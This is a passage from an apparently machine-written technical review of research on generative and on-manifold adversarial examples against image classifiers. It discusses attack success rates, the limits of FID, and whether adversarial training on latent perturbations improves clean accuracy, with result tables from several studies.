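With at most 100 queries per image, the search succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images, depending on which of eight classifiers it attacked. Successful searches took 6 to 14 queries on average. Images made against one classifier fooled a group of eleven, including the original target, 53% to 57% of the time. The FID was about 60.

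These edits are probably closer than perturbed latent codes to the changes a user would encounter. But an object in a new material may look convincing and still be something no photographer would find. The same language model also proposes and approves the edits, so it may miss its own mistakes.

Song and colleagues then reused the successful instructions on 21,500 other photographs of the same classes. On average, the classifiers mislabelled 42% to 44% of the edited images. These rates are closer to an error frequency than the original success rates, because the search didn't adapt the instructions to the new images. A simpler version of the method, without feedback or combined instructions, gave 27% to 31%. Both sets of rates include photographs the classifiers would have mislabelled without an edit.

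### What a success rate leaves out

Repeated attempts can turn a moderate error rate into a high success rate. If 30% of edits cause an error and the edits are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97% of the time. Even if only 5% cause an error, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 99.4% of the time. These figures are only a guide, because edits of the same photograph are not independent. Still, a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

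Guidance can have a much larger effect. Suppose that a classifier is wrong exactly when one coordinate, $z$, of a Gaussian latent code exceeds 4. Random sampling finds an error about 3 times in 100,000. Guidance that multiplies the density by $e^{6z}$ moves the mean of $z$ from 0 to 6, and 97.7% of the guided images are then errors. In a code of 16,384 numbers, this shift adds only about 0.1 to a typical length of 128, so a check on length would not detect it.

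Importance weights could in principle correct for the effect of adversarial guidance on which images are sampled. This is easier with samplers that add fresh noise at each step, because AdvDiff's guidance is equivalent to shifting that noise by $\sigma_t s \nabla \log p_f$. Comparing the probability of the shifted noise with and without guidance would give each image a weight. The published success rates are unweighted, so they don't estimate how often errors occur.

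These attacks don't measure the distance to the nearest error either. AdvDiff and NatADiff create new images, so there is no original to measure from. *Latent Transfer Attack* and MIRAGE start from a photograph but optimize for the strongest error rather than the smallest change. A valid image from either would give an upper bound on $r_{\mathrm{in}}$, probably a loose one.

### What a realism score leaves out

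FID compares averages over whole sets of images, so a few bad ones barely change it. If a share $q$ of the images is invalid and their average features differ from the rest by a vector $v$, the overall average moves by $qv$. If the two sets otherwise match, the part of FID that compares averages grows by about $q^2\|v\|^2$. When 1% of the images are invalid, this is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them were invalid.

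FID also depends on the number of images. NatADiff's FID was 66.5 with 2,000 images, but 201.1 in a test with 150 images and the same form of prompt. The standard clean set has only 1,000 images, which may be why clean photographs scored worse than some attacks.

Zheng also objects that FID relies on a classifier's features, which an attack on that classifier, or one that transfers to it, can distort without a matching change in the image's appearance. A poor FID may therefore partly reflect a successful attack. Dai and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the inception score, another common measure of image quality. For *Latent Transfer Attack*, the participants' judgements are better evidence than FID that the images looked altered.

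DiffAttack's results with ResNet-50 in three of these benchmarks show how little the numbers carry over from one to another:

| Benchmark | ResNet-50 | Transfer to ResNet-152 | Transfer to Inception-v3 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 92.8% | 21.1% | 43.9% | 20.5 |
| Collins and colleagues | 92.5% | 52.5% | 47.1% | 64.1 |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | 92.7% | 51.0% | 47.0% | 49.0 |

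The success rates on ResNet-50 are almost equal, but the highest FID is three times the lowest. Dai and colleagues started the attack from generated images, while the other two benchmarks used photographs, and the benchmarks also calculate FID differently. AdvDiff's FID of 16.2 and *Latent Transfer Attack*'s 96.9 come from different benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more realistic AdvDiff's images are.

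## Training classifiers on the examples found

Training a classifier on misclassified generated images is another way to test whether they are real errors on the data distribution or faults of the generator. If they are real errors, what the classifier learns from them should also apply to fresh data and raise its test accuracy. Training on generator faults should leave accuracy unchanged or lower it, because the classifier learns to label images that don't occur in the data distribution.

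The test can mislead in both directions. Accuracy may barely rise even when the examples are in-distribution, because the errors may be very rare. Correcting errors that occur once in 100,000 inputs adds at most 0.001 percentage points to accuracy, unless training also corrects errors on other inputs. Accuracy can also rise when the images are not in-distribution, because many kinds of altered images make it harder for a classifier to memorise its training set.

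### On-manifold adversarial training

Stutz and colleagues took ordinary adversarial training and replaced its pixel perturbations with latent ones. Their method chooses the classifier's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{|\zeta_j| \leq 0.3} L(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_i + \zeta)), y_i).$$

For each training image, the inner search looks for the latent shift that raises the loss most, within the same box as the attack. The outer step then changes the classifier's weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. With the exact decoder of FONTS, this is a form of data augmentation that picks the transformation the current classifier gets most wrong, instead of shifting and turning letters at random.

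Training on the examples found lowered test error on FONTS, where the search used the exact decoder, and on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where it used learned decoders. But the networks remained vulnerable to ordinary pixel attacks.

Stutz and colleagues concluded that in-distribution robustness is essentially generalisation, so whatever improves one improves the other. They also concluded that unconstrained robustness is a separate property, and that a classifier can in principle have both it and high accuracy. On this view, ordinary adversarial training lowers accuracy because its examples leave the data distribution. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, still describe this loss as usual, but they trace part of it instead to the difficulty of learning certain features of the images under attack. They propose using clean training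 to reduce it.

### Examples from generators and from eigenvectors

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a class-conditional variational autoencoder. They trained classifiers on pixel perturbations, latent perturbations or both, and attacked each one with PGD in pixel space and in latent space. The table shows the accuracies.

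| Data | Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Pixel | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
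| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.3% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pixel | 50.9% | 27.3% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent | 45.2% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 48.3% | 25.6% | 10.1% |

Each kind of training protects mainly against its own kind of attack, which supports the view that the two kinds of robustness are separate. But latent training never improved clean accuracy. It made almost no difference on MNIST, and on the two photograph datasets it reduced accuracy more than pixel training did.

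The generator is a likely cause. Xiao and colleagues report that their autoencoder modelled CIFAR-10 poorly and that even small latent changes blurred its images, so they kept the latent limit at 0.1, compared with 1 for MNIST. A classifier trained on such images has to use part of its capacity to fit blur that the test photographs don't contain. The low accuracy under latent attack may also overstate the classifiers' errors, since nobody checked whether people could still recognise the attacked images.

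After latent training on MNIST, the network correctly labelled 99.7% of digits altered by a single-step latent attack, but only 98.6% of clean digits. The attacked digits were apparently easier to classify than the real ones, possibly because the decoder receives the true class and can redraw an ambiguous 5 as a clear one before the attack begins.

To avoid depending on a generator, Xiao and colleagues also made examples from eigenvectors. They calculated the covariance matrix of each class's training images. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which those images vary most. The attack may add any combination of the chosen eigenvectors to the original image, as long as the combination's length stays within a limit. The limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, or a typical change of about 2/255 per pixel value, so the attack is very unlikely to change the image's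 true class.

This attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to 12% accuracy when it used the 500 directions of greatest variation, and to 22% when it used the 500 of least variation. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples are stronger. Their comparison gives both attacks the same budget, unlike a comparison between a latent limit and a pixel limit. However, images of one class effectively vary in only 10 or 20 directions, and adding an arbitrary mixture of 500 to a photograph may not produce another plausible photograph. The result concerns changes along directions in which the data vary a lot, and such changes can still take an image out of distribution.

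Training on perturbations limited to the top 100 eigenvectors gave 96.17% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper reports 92.14% for ordinary training and 95.71% for adversarial training, which is the reverse of the usual order and of its own CIFAR-100 results. The gain over ordinary training is therefore uncertain. It is about four points as reported, but only about half a point if the two figures were swapped by mistake. On CIFAR-100, training on the limited perturbations only matched ordinary training.

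### Why each kind of training misses the other attack

Xiao and colleagues explain the separation with a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and the learner estimates its mean and covariance. Let $\lambda_i$ be the true variance in direction $i$, and let $L$ be a constant that is larger when the attacker's budget is smaller. Ordinary adversarial training makes the learner overestimate the variance by the factor

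$$\frac{\lambda_i^{\mathrm{adv}}}{\lambda_i} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i}}.$$

With $L = 10$, a variance of 10 grows by 2%, while a variance of 0.1 grows by 162%. Pixel training therefore prepares the learner mainly for changes in directions where the data hardly vary. For latent training with a linear generator and data that fill only a low-dimensional subspace, $L$ replaces $L\lambda_i$, so the variance in every direction of the subspace grows by the same percentage, which is 19% for $L = 10$. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that, in trained networks, pixel training enlarged the smallest variances of the attacked images and latent training enlarged the largest.

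The model does not explain why latent training would improve accuracy. Multiplying all the variances by the same factor does not move the border between the two classes, so no prediction on the data changes. The model also assumes enough data to learn the true mean and covariance, so there is no generalisation gap for extra examples to close. Any gain in a real network must come from something the model omits, most obviously a shortage of training data.

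### Training on latent and pixel perturbations together

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, wanted images that their generator could reproduce exactly. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, found a latent code $w_i$ for each photograph, and replaced the photograph with its reconstruction $g(w_i)$. Their dual training adds two losses for each image:

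$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 4/255} L(f_\theta(g(w_i) + \delta), y_i) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \leq 0.02} L(f_\theta(g(w_i + \lambda)), y_i)\right].$$

The pixel perturbation $\delta$ and the latent perturbation $\lambda$ come from separate searches and never appear in the same image. The table shows clean accuracy on reconstructions of 7,200 test photographs and on the originals, then accuracy on the reconstructions under 50-step attacks.

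| Training | Reconstructions | Photographs | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 73.3% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent, one step | 80.8% | 79.2% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent, five steps | 78.1% | 73.9% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 74.7% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Here latent training does improve accuracy, by up to 6 points on reconstructions and 12 on photographs. Dual training keeps about half of the gain on reconstructions and nearly all of the robustness to pixel attacks. It also helps against seven attacks that the classifiers had not trained on. Under adversarial fog, for example, accuracy is 31.8%, compared with 19.8% after pixel training alone.

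The 12 points are hard to interpret because every classifier in the table was trained on reconstructions. Photographs differ slightly from reconstructions, and the classifier given ordinary training was 7.5 points less accurate on them. Even pixel training, which lowered accuracy on reconstructions, raised it on photographs by 3.9 points. Latent training may therefore help partly by making a classifier less dependent on the quirks of StyleGAN's reconstructions. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the original photographs, so it doesn't show whether latent training improves on that usual practice.

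The term "on-manifold" also fits these images only loosely, because Lin and colleagues searched StyleGAN's extended latent space. Like the separate vectors of Latent-HSJA, this space allows combinations that ordinary sampling never produces.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, combined the two kinds of perturbation by alternating between them. Their latent search has no fixed starting image. It looks for two codes whose images are close together but get different answers:

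$$\max_{z, z'}\ L(f(g(z)), f(g(z'))) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|g(z) - g(z')\| \leq 2\eta + 2\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the pixel perturbation to defend against, and $\eta$ is the greatest distance from a real image to the generator's range. If an attacker moves a real image $x$ to $x'$, some generated image lies within $\eta$ of $x$ and another within $\eta + \epsilon$ of $x'$. By the triangle inequality, the two generated images are at most $2\eta + 2\epsilon$ apart. Jalal and colleagues infer that a classifier that gives the same label to all generated pairs this close is safe near real images too. That would follow if the system replaced each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it. A classifier that receives the input directly can label all these pairs consistently and still change its output just outside the generator's range.

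For MNIST, they started with a network that had already undergone pixel training. They took one small training step on 50 pairs to bring the network's answers for the two images in each pair closer together, then ran five more passes of pixel training. They repeated this cycle about ten times. The table shows accuracy on real test digits under 40-step PGD, for two limits on the length of the perturbation.

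| Training | Limit 1.5 | Limit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| Pixel and latent pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

The whole procedure used only about 500 latent pairs. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs push the network out of one local minimum, so that pixel training can settle in a better one. If so, the improvement depends little on whether the pairs are in-distribution, and a random push might work too, but they didn't compare the latent pairs with one.

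The second column may also be misleading. All three networks had trained against perturbations of length 1.5. Raising the limit to 2.5 lowered the accuracy of the other two by 14 and 22 points, but lowered this one's by only 1. Accuracy that barely falls as the limit rises is a common sign that PGD is missing errors. Running 100 steps instead of 40 made almost no difference, but more steps don't help if the gradients are uninformative.

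Jalal and colleagues found that when training used the pairs too often, the classifier could overfit to the generator's artifacts and end up guessing at random on real digits. This is to be expected when training examples are faults of the generator.

A pair can also be a false alarm, since the search doesn't use true labels. On CelebA, it often produced pairs of faces with features of both sexes, and the classifier may be right to change its prediction between them. After training on such pairs, the share that received different predictions fell from 57% to 22%, and the classifier became less confident about borderline faces. That may well be an improvement, but the training did not correct known errors.

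### Whether in-distribution robustness is generalisation

Stutz and colleagues' claim is partly true by definition, since a classifier that makes no errors on the data has no in-distribution adversarial examples. The rest of the claim, that robustness and accuracy rise and fall together in classifiers that do make errors, needs evidence. The two did so on FONTS and EMNIST, and latent robustness followed accuracy closely in Buzhinsky and colleagues' experiments on CelebA faces.

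The training experiments show that accuracy under latent attack and accuracy on clean images are different properties, because the first rose while the second fell. On MNIST, latent training raised accuracy under latent attack from 10.7% to 96.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, moving from a one-step to a five-step search in training raised accuracy under latent attack from 20.2% to 27.5% but lowered accuracy on photographs from 79.2% to 73.9%.

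A geometric explanation is that robustness depends on how errors are arranged as well as on how many there are. Training could merge scattered pockets of errors without changing the total number of errors, which would improve robustness without changing accuracy. Accuracy and robustness would still be correlated across classifiers that differ mainly in their error rates. This explanation also fits Madan and colleagues' finding that networks with nearly identical test accuracy can differ greatly in in-distribution robustness.

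The MNIST and ImageNet results may be weak evidence against the claim, because they rest on learned generators. If many of the attacked images were implausible, those experiments measured robustness to the generator's faults, which can easily differ from generalisation. The spheres experiment avoids this problem because its generator is exact, and even a network that passed millions of random tests there had errors close by. There is good support for the weaker claim that lowering the test error usually improves in-distribution robustness, but improving in-distribution robustness does not reliably lower the test error.

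### StyleGAN examples and auxiliary-classifier examples

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) report both a gain and a loss in accuracy on clean images. Their own method perturbs StyleGAN's style variables, which control layout, objects and colour, and its noise variables, which control fine detail. To avoid unrealistic images, it keeps only those that fool the classifier within ten steps. It then trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They also trained classifiers on images found with the search method of Song, Kushman and colleagues, which uses an auxiliary classifier to keep the intended class.

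| Data | Source of the examples | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | StyleGAN | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | StyleGAN | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| MNIST | Song and colleagues' search | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| SVHN | Song and colleagues' search | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| CelebA faces | Song and colleagues' search | 98.0% | 96.9% |

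The losses are larger than the gains. On MNIST, the error rate more than tripled, from 0.5% to 1.8%. The CIFAR-10 gain is 40 more test images classified correctly out of 10,000, which could be within the variation between training runs, though accuracy also rose in two other cases. The accuracy of a classifier of cars and cats also rose from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs from outside its training set.

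Poursaeed and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the requirement that two classifiers disagree, which they think lowers image quality. Wrong labels could be just as important, because training on a 6 labelled as a 5 teaches the classifier a mistake. When Song and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, workers rejected the intended class for 9% to 16% of the images, depending on the dataset. In Poursaeed and colleagues' user study, the majority vote differed from the intended label for only 0.8% of the StyleGAN images. The gap is wide, although the two studies used different panels and targets.

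The gains are weak evidence that the StyleGAN images are in-distribution. In the same paper, a classifier trained with AdvProp reached 89.4% on the LSUN scenes, 0.1 points below the StyleGAN method. AdvProp uses ordinary pixel perturbations but gives clean and altered images separate normalisation layers. So images outside the data distribution can improve clean accuracy about as much, with a suitable training procedure.

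The LSUN classifier's robustness also looks unusually high. After StyleGAN training, it kept 39.4% accuracy under PGD on pixels, while the latent-trained classifiers of Xiao and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues kept almost none. The noise variables probably explain much of the difference. StyleGAN adds a separate field of random noise at each layer, so a search over those fields can change fine detail almost as freely as a pixel attack.

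### Why clean accuracy rises in some studies and falls in others

The dataset can't fully explain why the results differ. On CIFAR-10, latent training with a variational autoencoder lowered accuracy by 12.9 points, while latent training with StyleGAN raised it by 0.4. In classifying faces as male or female, training on examples from one search lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and training on examples from another raised it by 0.5, although the second set of faces had a higher resolution.

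Generator quality fits the pattern best. The large losses came from an autoencoder that the researchers who used it describe as too weak for the data, and the clearest gains on photographs came from StyleGAN. But none of these studies varied only the generator. The CIFAR-10 studies also differed in their classifiers, latent limits and rules for which images to keep.

The evidence is most direct for search strength, because Lin and colleagues varied it while keeping the generator, data and latent limit fixed. Their five-step search improved accuracy less than their one-step search. Both searches stay inside the same box around the original code, but the five-step search finds more damaging images there, and those may more often be distorted or have changed class. Examples that are easy to find seem to be more useful for training than the worst ones available, and the ten-step cut-off of Poursaeed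 and colleagues rests on a similar idea.

It is also unclear how much the search contributes. Even without an attack, a generator can improve a classifier by supplying more varied images. Poursaeed and colleagues point out that in a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, adversarial training with StyleGAN could do worse on coloured digits than training on random samples from the generator. The main comparison by Poursaeed and colleagues has no classifier trained on unperturbed StyleGAN images, so the effect of the errors can't be separated from the effect of the extra images.

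Examples made with diffusion models would need the same control. If AdvDiff's images are really mostly ordinary adversarial examples, training on them should improve pixel robustness and do little for clean accuracy. NatADiff's images sometimes contain objects of both classes, so someone would have to check the labels before training on them, or the training would repeat the problem with Song and colleagues' digits.
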